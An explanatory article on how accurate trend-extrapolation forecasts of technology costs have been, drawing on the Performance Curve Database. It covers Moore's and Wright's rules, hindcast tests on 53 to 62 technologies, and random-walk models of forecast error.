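# How accurate are technology forecasts that extrapolate a trend without explaining it?

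## What a mechanism-free forecast is and how it is tested

Technology forecasting means estimating a technology's future cost or performance. One widely used method is trend extrapolation, which fits a line or curve to past figures and extends it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that apply this method and noted that its success depends on the choice of curve. An extrapolation is mechanism-free when it extends a past statistical pattern without modelling its causes, such as research budgets or factory design.

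*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) traces the price of solar panels. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10% a year on average. If it kept falling at that rate, a watt would cost about $0.29 after another ten years. An investor in 2013 would have needed to know how far to trust that forecast.

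Other energy prices give reason to suspect that solar prices could rise again. The inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no clear trend, and the cost of American nuclear electricity rose two- or threefold. The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts, but Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They test extrapolation by applying the same simple rule to many technologies at many past dates and measuring how wrong it would have been.

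### Two rules for extending a trend

A cost that falls 10% a year goes from $100 to $90, then $81, then $72.90. The drop in dollars shrinks every year, so an ordinary graph shows a curve that flattens out. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the drop from $100 to $90 is as tall as the drop from $10 to $9, and the curve becomes a straight line. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying the cost by 0.9 each year adds the same amount, −0.105, to its natural logarithm. The average of these yearly changes is called the drift, written μ.

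Small errors in a trend's estimated slope compound over time. If a cost falls 8% a year but the forecaster assumes 10%, the cost will be 25% higher than forecast after ten years and 55% higher after twenty.

A Moore-type forecast assumes that this constant percentage change continues. The name comes from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. For costs the rule is

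cost = B·exp(−μt)

where B is the starting cost, t is the time in years and μ is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. (Farmer and Lafond drop the minus sign and give a falling cost a negative μ.)

- With B = $100 and μ = 0.105, the cost after 10 years is 100·exp(−1.05), or about $35.
- After 20 years it is 100·exp(−2.1), or about $12.

A Wright-type forecast replaces the calendar with production. Theodore Wright published a study of aeroplane manufacture in 1936, and Farmer (2008), in *Patterns of technological evolution*, credits the Boston Consulting Group with carrying the idea over to the costs of whole industries in 1968. Here cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

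cost = B·x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, B is the cost when x = 1 and w sets the steepness.

- With B = $100 and w = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%: $80 at 2 units, $64 at 4.
- Ten doublings, to 1,024 units, bring it to about $11.

The two rules can describe the same history. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, fitted both to 4,405 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025. The cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload, or by 2.9% a year. The yearly figure depends on how it is calculated. Average costs were $87,023 a kilogram in 1960 and $3,868 in 2025, and a line through those two points falls by about 4.7% a year. The fitted line also reflects the years between, when costs plunged in the 1960s, stalled until the early 1990s and then fell again.

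The two rules give different forecasts when the pace of production changes. If factories suddenly start doubling their output faster, a Wright-type forecast falls faster too, while a Moore-type forecast does not change. A Wright-type forecaster therefore also has to forecast production. In the comparison on 62 technologies, the difference in accuracy between the two rules was small.

Wright's rule looks more like an explanation than Moore's, because many economists read it as "learning by doing": people who make more of a thing get better at making it. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, use the rule without committing to that reading. Economies of scale, input prices and research spending can all produce a similar curve, and causation can also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more and so raises production.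 For example, Terzi and Nicoli found that before 1995 the whole decline in rocket launch costs came from payload moving to cheaper families of rocket, while costs within families rose. After 1995, both learning within families and the move to cheaper ones contributed. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants to know next decade's launch price, but it matters to a government that plans to lower the price by subsidising production, because the plan works only if production causes the fall.

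### Why a good fit is not enough

"A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well," says the editor of a leading forecasting journal, quoted in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016). A flexible enough curve can pass through ten data points and still miss the eleventh by a wide margin. Simple curves can mislead too. The early part of an S-curve, which eventually levels off at a ceiling, looks just like an exponential, according to *technological forecasting*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong.

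*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), the first large test of these rules, included a formula from the economist William Nordhaus that makes cost depend on both time and cumulative production. The formula contains both the Moore-type and the Wright-type rule, so it can fit past data at least as well as either. But its out-of-sample errors, meaning its errors on years not used in the fitting, were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The difficulty is that production has usually grown at a steady rate, so time and the logarithm of production rise together. Many different ways of splitting the effect on cost between them fit the past almost equally well, but give very different forecasts once production speeds up or slows down.

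### Hindcasting

The remedy is the hindcast, a forecast made as if from a past date, with only the data up to that date, and scored against what happened next.

In an invented example, a technology costs $100 in 1990 and $60 in 1995. To test a forecast made in 1995, the tester uses only prices up to that year. The estimation window, m, is the number of past yearly changes used in the fit, here the five from 1990 to 1995. The average yearly change in log price is (ln 60 − ln 100)/5 = −0.102, a fall of 9.7% a year. The tester extends that rate from the 1995 price over a forecast horizon, τ, of five years and gets $36 for 2000. The tester then compares this forecast with the actual 2000 price, $45, and records the error. The tester does the same for the 1996 to 1999 forecasts, then moves to 1996, drops the oldest change from the window, adds the newest and repeats the process.

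Moving the starting date matters because the result of a single test can depend on luck. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, notes that one outlier or one sudden shift in level can make a poor method beat a better one. Repeating the test also produces many forecasts from a short series. With a five-year window, a series of 11 yearly prices yields 15 forecasts, one of 20 yields 105 and one of 40 yields 595. These forecasts are far from independent, because a price shock in 1998, for example, distorts every forecast that starts before it and ends after it.

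Researchers extrapolate trends in different ways. Nagy and colleagues fitted a line by least squares to all the data before the chosen year and extended that line to make the forecast, even when the latest price was well above or below it. Farmer and Lafond used only the most recent changes, usually five, and started from the latest price, as in the example above. They found this more accurate on average, especially for short-term forecasts.

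Wright-type forecasts also depend on future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues gave their hindcasts the true later production figures, a common practice in this literature. This isolates the rule itself but leaves out the error from predicting production. Terzi and Nicoli's test included this kind of error. They fitted their launch curve to data up to 2015 and forecast costs to 2025, so they had to project the payload as well, and they tried several growth rates. The 30-year average rate did best, with costs inside the model's margins of error until 2023, though all the versions tended to underestimate the fall. Nobody in 2015 could have known which growth rate would work best, so the best version's result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy.

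### Turning errors into factors

Testers score forecasts by their logarithmic error, which is the logarithm of the actual value minus the logarithm of the forecast, because a $9 miss matters far more for a light bulb than for a jet engine. In the invented example, the error is ln 45 − ln 36 = 0.22. For costs, a positive error means that progress was slower than forecast. The measure also gives forecasts of double and half the true value errors of the same size, 0.69, whereas in percentages one is 100% too high and the other is 50% too low.

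Undoing the logarithm gives the error factor, or how many times too high or too low the forecast was. An error of 0.22 in natural logarithms becomes exp(0.22), a factor of 1.25. Some papers use base-10 logarithms, where an error of 0.5 means a factor of about three, so log errors from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same base.

| Error factor | Size of error, natural log | Size of error, base-10 log |
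|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

Positive and negative errors cancel in a plain average, so a method that is always wrong by a factor of three could still have an average error of zero. The tests therefore use absolute or squared errors.

### The Performance Curve Database

Most of the evidence comes from a single collection, the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute built from research articles, government reports and market research. A typical series gives a product's inflation-adjusted unit cost or price and the quantity produced each year. For their 2013 test, Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both figures and a unit that kept the same function throughout. That left 62 technologies, with series of 10 to 39 years.

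Farmer and Lafond later removed near-duplicates and added data from elsewhere, including DNA sequencing, to reach 66 series. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) offers a public copy, which runs from 1929 to 2013. Of the 66, 53 showed a statistically significant improvement, and their makeup may surprise anyone who expects computers:

| Sector | Improving series |
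|---|---|
| Chemicals (including metals such as aluminium) | 39 |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 |
| Energy | 4 |
| Consumer goods | 3 |
| Food | 2 |
| Genomics | 1 |

Many of the chemical series stop around 1970 because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The rates of improvement vary widely. Each year, milk production improved by about 2%, while the cost of sequencing DNA fell by more than half.

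The researchers used the data they could find rather than a random sample of technologies, and these were largely experience curves that someone had already thought worth publishing. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the results extend to other technologies. The tests on 53 technologies show more of the effects of selection. The measurements are also imperfect. A 1970 television was a better product than a 1950 one, and some series record prices, which change with profit margins as well as costs. Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would make the forecasts look better.

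The shortness of the series is a harder problem. Many have only 15 or 20 points. A ten-year forecast based on a five-year window needs at least 16 yearly prices to be tested once, and a 20-year series allows only five such forecasts, which overlap almost completely. That is too little data to judge how reliable a single technology's trend is. Farmer and Lafond therefore pool the errors from many series. They assume that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in their drift and their volatility, K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift. They call this a bold assumption, but it makes the results useful because a forecaster with one short series can use the errors from dozens of others to estimate how reliable a forecast is.

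The evidence has to show how large the errors were, at what horizons and for which technologies, and whether similar errors can be expected for trends in artificial intelligence. The Oxford researchers' current forecasting programme covers how fast AI tools spread and how quickly their capabilities improve, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer*. Many AI series are only a few years old and move much faster than the price of aluminium or even of solar panels. They are too young to have ten-year forecast errors, so any such error rate has to come from older technologies, and it applies only if AI progress behaves like progress in those technologies.

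## Comparing forecasting formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used their 62 cost series to compare six forecasting formulas. Each estimates the logarithm of a product's unit cost from the date, the quantity produced, or both. In the table, t is the year, q is that year's production, x is cumulative production through that year, and a, b and c are constants that the forecaster fits to past data.

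| Formula | What cost depends on | Logarithm of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | a·t + b |
| Wright | Cumulative production | a·log x + b |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | a·log(x − q) + b |
| Goddard | This year's production | a·log q + b |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and all earlier production | a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | a·t + c·log x + b |

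In 1982, Goddard attributed falling costs entirely to economies of scale, so Goddard's formula uses only the current year's output. If a factory halves its production, this formula gives a higher unit cost, while Wright's rule gives a slightly lower one because the total produced to date is still growing.

Nagy and colleagues hindcast every series with each formula. All the formulas except Moore's relied on the production figures for the later years.

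The hindcasts produced 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each of the five formulas that remained after Nordhaus's was dropped. Most of the errors came from long series, because a 39-year series contains 741 pairs of an earlier and a later year, while a 10-year series contains only 45.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Because these forecasts overlap, the 7,549 errors provide much less evidence than 7,549 independent tests would, and a simple comparison of averages could make chance differences between formulas look real. Nagy and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model in which two errors from the same series are more similar when their starting years and target years are close together.

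They also looked for a simple description of how errors grow. After trying a family of transformations, they settled on the square root of the absolute log error, which rises in roughly a straight line with the forecast horizon τ:

√|log error| = α + β·τ

For the five formulas, the intercept α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and the slope β was between 0.024 and 0.028 a year. The intercept is above zero partly because a line fitted to the whole history rarely passes through the latest price, so even a very short forecast has some error.

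Converting these numbers into error factors requires the base of the logarithm. The equations give only "log", but the caption of one graph equates an error of 10^0.5, or about 3, with a prediction three times the actual value. The base is therefore 10. With an intercept of 0.175 and a slope of 0.025, the typical errors are:

| Horizon in years | Square root of log error | Log error, base 10 | Error factor |
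|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.181 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.550 | 0.303 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.456 | 2.9 |

With natural logarithms, the same figures would have meant a factor of only 1.6 after 20 years.

Nagy and colleagues write in their abstract that forecast error grows at "a typical rate of 2.5% per year". The 2.5% is the slope β, a yearly rise of 0.025 in the square root of a logarithm. A reader who took it as a 2.5% error in cost for each year ahead would expect a forecast to be off by about 50% after 20 years, but the typical forecast is off by a factor of 2.9. That factor also grows faster over time, by about 2.5% in the second year of a forecast and about 8% in the twentieth.

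These factors make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were, because they come from squaring an average square root, which gives large misses less weight than averaging the log errors directly would. The 20-year figure also comes from few technologies, since testing a 20-year forecast requires a series of more than 20 years. The longest series in the collection were for primary aluminium, primary magnesium, transistors and DRAM (computer memory chips).

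### Which formula did best

Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was not far behind. The clearest differences were at the two ends of the range of horizons:

- Goddard's formula had a significantly higher intercept than the other four, so it did worst on short forecasts.
- The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula had a significantly steeper slope than Wright's, lagged Wright's and Goddard's, so it did worst on long ones.
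- Moore's slope was steeper than Wright's by an amount on the border of statistical significance.

Nagy and colleagues infer from the weak short-term results of Goddard's formula that past production contains information about cost that current production lacks, which suggests some learning. But Goddard's formula was not much worse, so they think economies of scale matter too. They could not separate the two explanations well with their data because annual production rarely fell by much in any of the series.

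Forecast error depended far more on the technology than on the formula. The statistical model adjusts the intercept and slope for each technology, and the slope adjustments ranged from about −0.018 to +0.015. With an average intercept, the ten-year error factor goes from about 1.15 to 2.1 across that range. Between the formulas with the best and worst slopes, it rises only from 1.5 to 1.6.

Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Figures from Lafond and colleagues' later test of 51 technologies help explain this. The yearly change in the log cost of sodium had a standard deviation of 0.023, against 0.383 for DRAM. Knowing only that a formula has a typical ten-year error of 1.5 therefore doesn't help much in estimating the likely error for a particular product.

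### Why the richer formulas did worse

An invented example shows how Nordhaus's formula could fit the past well and still forecast badly. The logarithm of cumulative production rises by 0.10 a year, and the logarithm of cost falls by 0.05 a year. Each row of the table below fits that history perfectly. Production growth then doubles to 0.20 a year, and the last column shows the forecast for a product that now costs $100.

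| Yearly fall in log cost credited to time | Fall credited to each unit rise in log production | Forecast cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | $61 |
| 0 | 0.5 | $37 |
| −0.05 | 1 | $22 |
| 0.15 | −1 | $165 |

The first row is Moore's rule and the second is Wright's. In the third row, costs rise with time and fall steeply with production, and in the fourth they do the reverse. Neither of these last two is plausible as a theory, but least squares can still select them because real prices contain noise and it selects whichever combination matches that noise best. One more year of data can move the estimate from one row to another. The formula overfits because it is flexible enough to fit random variation in past prices that will not recur.

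The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula also has an extra constant, which Nagy and colleagues blame for its poor long-range forecasts. It failed less badly, probably because annual production fluctuates more than the running total, making the two easier to tell apart. Lafond and colleagues observe that fitting more than one constant to series this short often makes forecasts worse.

### Sahal's identity

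Moore's and Wright's rules rest on different ideas about progress, so their near tie needs an explanation. Devendra Sahal had supplied one in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially with time, as in Moore's rule, and that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g:

cost = B·exp(−μt)

x = A·exp(gt)

The second equation gives the date in terms of production, t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting that into the first gives

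cost = B·(x/A)^(−μ/g)

This is Wright's rule with an exponent of

w = μ/g

When production grows exponentially, a Moore-type trend is also a Wright-type trend. If log cost falls by 0.10 a year (μ) and log cumulative production rises by 0.30 a year (g), w is 0.33 and each doubling of cumulative production appears to cut cost by about 21%. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. When they measured w, μ and g separately for each technology, w was close to μ/g.

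The estimates that Lafond and colleagues published for their 51 technologies show where the identity holds and where it weakens:

| Product | Yearly fall in log cost, μ | Yearly rise in log cumulative production, g | μ/g | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
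| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is poorest for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. Such cases are rare because cumulative production adds up all previous years, so one bad year hardly changes the total. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.256 for production but only 0.040 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing and found that it predicted the steadiness of the real series fairly well.

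The identity also explains some implausible learning rates. For isopropyl alcohol, the fitted w of 1.68 implies that cost falls by 69% with every doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative production grew by only about a fifth over the nine years of the series, so nobody had observed what a doubling does to cost. The exponent is large because it is the ratio of a modest fall in cost to a very small rise in production.

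### The test on 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues used the same short-window method as Farmer and Lafond. They tested 51 of the 53 improving technologies from that earlier test. They left out DNA sequencing, which lacked production data, and electric ranges, whose production did not grow. They forecast up to 20 years ahead and scored both rules on the same dates.

The two rules usually made similar errors. When Moore's forecast was too high, Wright's almost always was too, and by a similar amount. Wright's forecasts were slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, but Lafond and colleagues gave this difference little weight because few forecasts reached that far ahead.

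They also extended the random-walk error formula for Moore-type forecasts to work out when Wright's rule should be more accurate. If the rule is true, it forecasts best where past production growth was erratic, because varied growth rates make it easier to estimate how cost responds to production. Production of most of the 51 technologies grew too smoothly for this to help.

Wright's small lead also depended on having the true production figures, and wrong guesses about production can cause large errors. For solar panels, w is 0.38. Suppose the forecaster expects log cumulative production to rise by 0.32 a year, as it had in the past, but it actually rises by 0.20. Even if Wright's rule holds exactly, the cost after ten years will be about 1.6 times the forecast. That error alone is as large as the typical ten-year error that Nagy and colleagues found. For someone who wants the cost in a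 given year and has no special knowledge of future production, Moore's rule is easier to use and probably no less accurate.

### An earlier test that favoured Wright

Lafond and colleagues mention a contrary earlier result, a 2008 article by Stephan Alberth that they say found Wright's rule "vastly superior" to a time trend. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth 2007), a working-paper version, tests only Wright-type curves, but it describes an approach quite different from that of the later tests.

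Alberth used 12 technologies, including gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol, laser diodes and the Ford Model T. The forecasts began with a curve through two data points, and Alberth added the later points one at a time. Alberth measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production, from one to six, rather than in years. One doubling typically took two to six years, and the data allowed up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead. Only four technologies had enough data for six doublings.

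The average log error after one doubling was not significantly different from zero, so on a log scale the forecasts had no clear tendency to be too high or too low. But log errors can cancel even when actual costs exceed the forecasts on average. For example, if the actual cost is equally likely to be double or half the forecast, the average log error is zero, but the average actual cost is 1.25 times the forecast. Alberth found that the forecasts were too optimistic on average in money terms, and more so at longer horizons. A government that budgets for many technologies would therefore tend to set aside too little.

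A forecast with a small percentage error can also be weak if the cost changed little. Six forecasts of the cost of electricity from combined-cycle gas turbines, made two doublings (about eight or nine years) ahead, ranged from 18% too low to 10% too high. But that cost fell by only 22% over the whole 16-year series, from 4.3 to 3.37 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an 18% error is nearly as large as the change being predicted.

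Small errors in a cost curve can lead to very large errors in a decision based on it. Alberth calculated the learning investment, the extra money that buyers must spend on a new technology before it becomes as cheap as the old one. For Brazilian ethanol, measured against an approximate petrol price, the forecasts of this total were wrong by more than a factor of ten until buyers had spent about 70% of it. The gas-turbine forecasts were also wrong by a factor of ten or more in some periods. The total depends on where a gently sloping cost curve crosses a nearly flat price line, and a slight change in slope moves that point a long way.

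Alberth also tried giving recent data more weight, by 10% or 20% a year. This reduced the average bias but generally made the errors more scattered. Having more data also reduced bias and increased the spread of the log errors by about 50%, but Alberth considered that finding inconclusive because it depended heavily on which technologies were in the sample.

The difference in method may explain much of the disagreement about Wright's rule. A forecast measured in doublings doesn't have to predict when each doubling will happen, and in Alberth's data doublings took longer as a technology matured. A time trend fitted during an early boom would keep falling at the boom's pace after production had slowed, whereas a Wright-type forecast would fall more slowly as production slowed. Alberth also acknowledges that all 12 technologies had achieved some success. The later tests deserve more weight as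 a guide to ordinary cases because they cover four to five times as many technologies.

These results are a weaker guide to cases in which production growth changes sharply because, as Nagy and colleagues acknowledge, their database contains too few such cases to separate the two rules. They suspect that Moore's rule does significantly worse over long periods, partly because progress in information technology has accelerated over the decades. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence on the other side. Funk and Magee found large improvements in technologies before they were produced commercially, and Magee and co-authors found steady exponential progress in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

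### Why the tie says little about causes

Sahal's identity implies that when production grows steadily, Moore's rule will fit even if costs fall because manufacturers learn from production, and Wright's rule will fit just as well even if costs fall for unrelated reasons.

Price adds a further complication, because falling costs can themselves raise production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model from Nordhaus to show how this distorts the curve. Let a be the yearly fall in log cost that would happen anyway, b the true effect of cumulative production, d the growth in demand from causes other than price, and ε the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. A forecaster who fits Wright's rule will then find

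w = (a + b·d)/(a·ε + d)

Suppose that production has no effect on cost, so b is 0. Costs fall by 0.05 a year anyway, demand grows by 0.05 a year for reasons unrelated to cost, and ε is 1. The formula gives w = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5, so each doubling of production appears to cut cost by 29%. If a government relied on that curve and subsidised a doubling of production, the subsidy would not reduce cost.

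Separating the two effects requires production that changes for reasons unrelated to cost and does not follow a smooth exponential. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and needs at the front largely determined orders. An official review board wrote that in procurement "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production then levelled off and fell. Output of one Ford armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, while the labour hours needed per car kept falling more or less steadily. That pattern fits Wright's rule better than Goddard's.

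They assembled three datasets, partly from Ford's archives and a declassified government handbook, and estimated the effect of cumulative production with and without a separate time trend. The cuts per doubling of cumulative production below follow from their estimates.

| Data | Series | Cut per doubling, production alone | Cut per doubling, with a time trend | Share of the total fall credited to the time trend |
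|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by army branch | 7 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Production experience seems to have lowered costs, but a plain Wright curve overstated its effect, by roughly three-quarters in the two datasets that record costs or prices. The final version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered roughly equally. Once Lafond and colleagues had allowed for both, the current month's output had a negligible effect, which is further evidence against Goddard's explanation.

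The contract-price result is the least secure. It leaves out the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing at rising prices. With a separate time trend for each remaining branch, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. The contract-price and unit-cost results also depend on guesses about how much factories had produced before the war, and other plausible guesses could raise the time trend's share to about 70%. The data also omit research spending, which grew quickly during the war, so some of its effect may be attributed to experience or time.

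The roughly equal split comes from a period when military production grew extraordinarily fast. If production had grown more slowly, experience would have accounted for a smaller share of the total fall in costs, even with the same effect per doubling. The effect also varied greatly between products, and Lafond and colleagues conclude that subsidising demand is likely to work only for products whose costs have responded well to production in the past.

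If the split were equal for solar panels, both simple rules would be wrong when production growth changed. Solar panels' log cost fell by 0.12 a year while log cumulative production rose by 0.32. If production growth halved to 0.16 a year, Moore's rule would still forecast a yearly fall of 0.12 in log cost and Wright's would forecast 0.06, but the actual fall would be 0.09. After ten years, Moore's forecast would be about 26% below the actual cost and Wright's about 35% above it.

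## Predicting the size of forecast errors on 53 technologies

Forecast errors vary so much between technologies that Farmer and Lafond wanted a way to calculate each technology's error range in advance. They modeled cost as a simple random process, worked out how large forecast errors would be if real costs followed this model, and compared the result with the errors from hindcasts of 53 technologies.

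### Shocks that last

The process they chose is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost, y, changes by the drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift is negative when cost is falling. The shocks follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility.

Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a fixed line with random scatter, e, around it:

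y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The two models make different predictions after an unusual year. Suppose a product costs $100 and its price normally falls 10% a year, but in year 2 a shortage makes it 20% more expensive than expected.

| Year | Price with scatter around a fixed line | Price in a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $90 | $90 |
| 2 | $97.20 | $97.20 |
| 3 | $72.90 | $87.48 |
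| 4 | $65.61 | $78.73 |

With the fixed line, the price is back on its old path by year 3. In the random walk, it resumes its 10% fall from the higher level, so it stays 20% above its old path unless later shocks cancel the first.

The choice of model also determines how fast uncertainty grows. If a forecaster knew the fixed line exactly, a forecast for 20 years ahead would be as accurate as one for next year. In a random walk, each year adds an unpredictable shock, so errors grow even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly. Most of the cost series are too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk for its better forecasting record.

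### Where the error comes from

The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the estimated drift, μ̂, once for each year ahead. The actual cost follows the true drift and also collects the shocks of the intervening years:

forecast = y(t) + μ̂·τ

actual = y(t) + μ·τ + the next τ shocks

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

error = τ·(μ − μ̂) + the next τ shocks

The size of each part follows from two rules about variance, the square of the standard deviation. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ².

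- Each future shock has a variance of K², so τ of them together have a variance of K²·τ.
- The estimated drift is an average of m past changes. Averaging divides the variance by m, which leaves K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, so its contribution is K²·τ²/m.

The past shocks that distort the drift estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions add:

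error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the data window. At longer horizons, most of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the true drift. The table below uses a five-year window and a volatility of 0.10, about that of titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal.

| Horizon τ | Future shocks, τ | Drift error, τ²/5 | Total | Error factor at one standard deviation |
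|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.37 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1.73 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 100 | 2.72 |

More data would shrink only the drift error. With 20 past changes instead of five, the total for a 20-year forecast would fall from 100 to 40, and with unlimited data it would still be 20.

A short window also makes the forecast sensitive to single prices. The average yearly change in log cost is the latest value minus the value m years earlier, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out. If a recording mistake makes the latest price 10% too high and the window is five years, the ten-year forecast comes out 33% too high. The wrong starting point raises the forecast by 10%, and the wrong drift raises it by a further 21%.

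### One scale for all technologies

A log error of 0.5 after ten years, or a factor of 1.65, would be unremarkable for DRAM, whose volatility is 0.38, but very unusual for American milk, whose volatility is 0.02. With a five-year window, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 for the DRAM forecast and 0.11 for the milk forecast, so the error is about a quarter of a standard deviation for DRAM and more than four for milk.

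Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the standard deviation the formula gave for it. If the model is right, these scaled errors all follow the same distribution, whatever the technology or forecast horizon. Farmer and Lafond could therefore test the formula on all 53 technologies at once.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. If a volatile technology happens to change steadily for five years, the estimate can be too low, which makes a later error large relative to it. The scaled errors should therefore follow a Student distribution, which resembles the normal one but has fatter tails, especially when the window is short. With five changes, a 95% range has to extend 2.78 estimated standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.96. For an estimated volatility of 0.10, that widens the ten-year range from a factor of 2.9 each way to a factor of 4.6.

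With five-year windows, the 53 series allow 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 reach no more than 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond based their main results on those 6,391 because few series are long enough to test longer forecasts. Including the others, which reach up to 73 years ahead, changed the results little.

To allow for the overlap between forecasts, Farmer and Lafond generated an artificial cost series for each technology, with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one, and ran the same hindcasts on it. They repeated this thousands of times to estimate how much the results would vary by chance if the model were true.

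### Shocks that come in runs

The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the simple formula predicted, but they were larger than predicted throughout. The squared errors were about twice the predicted ones, so a range based on the formula would have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 on the log scale.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to shocks that are not independent. If a year of unusually slow progress tends to precede another, shocks cancel less often and the cost wanders further from its trend. They allowed for this with one more parameter, θ:

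y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1)

Here v is each year's new surprise, and a fraction θ of it recurs the following year. With θ = 0.63, a surprise that raises log cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year, so the lasting effect is 1.63 times the initial one. Over a long period, each surprise therefore adds 1.63², or 2.66, times its own variance to the variance of the total change in log cost. But the yearly changes, from which the forecaster measures K, have a variance of only 1 + 0.63², or 1.40, times that of a surprise. The ratio of 2.66 to 1.40 is 1.9, roughly the missing factor of two.

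In their later work on Wright-type forecasts, Lafond and colleagues gave a convenient approximation for long windows and horizons:

error variance ≈ K²·(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)

With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well for forecasts three to 20 years ahead. At one and two years, the observed errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but within the range expected by chance. The scaled errors also closely followed the predicted Student distribution. Between 16% and 21% of simulated datasets deviated from that distribution by more than the real data did, depending on how Farmer and Lafond measured the deviation. With θ at 0.25, the figure was 0.1% to 1.1%, and the fit was worse still with independent shocks.

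They also considered whether occasional extreme shocks could explain the gap. In simulations, such shocks mainly increased the errors at short horizons, but the real errors were too large at long horizons too.

Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to match the real errors, so the good match is less impressive than it looks. They ran 3,000 simulations for each candidate θ and kept the value whose simulated errors were closest to the real ones, averaged over all 20 horizons. In each hindcast they estimated drift and volatility from earlier data only, but they fitted θ to the same errors it was then used to explain. Still, a single value had to match the errors at all 20 horizons, and it could easily have failed.

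Estimating θ directly from each cost series gave an average of about 0.27, well below 0.63, after excluding eight series with extreme estimates. Part of that 0.27 may come from how people record prices. Averaging a pure random walk within each year gives neighbouring changes a correlation of about 0.25, which is equivalent to a θ of about 0.27, but such averaging cannot explain a θ of 0.63. Farmer and Lafond point out that estimates from such short series are unreliable and acknowledge that a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong.

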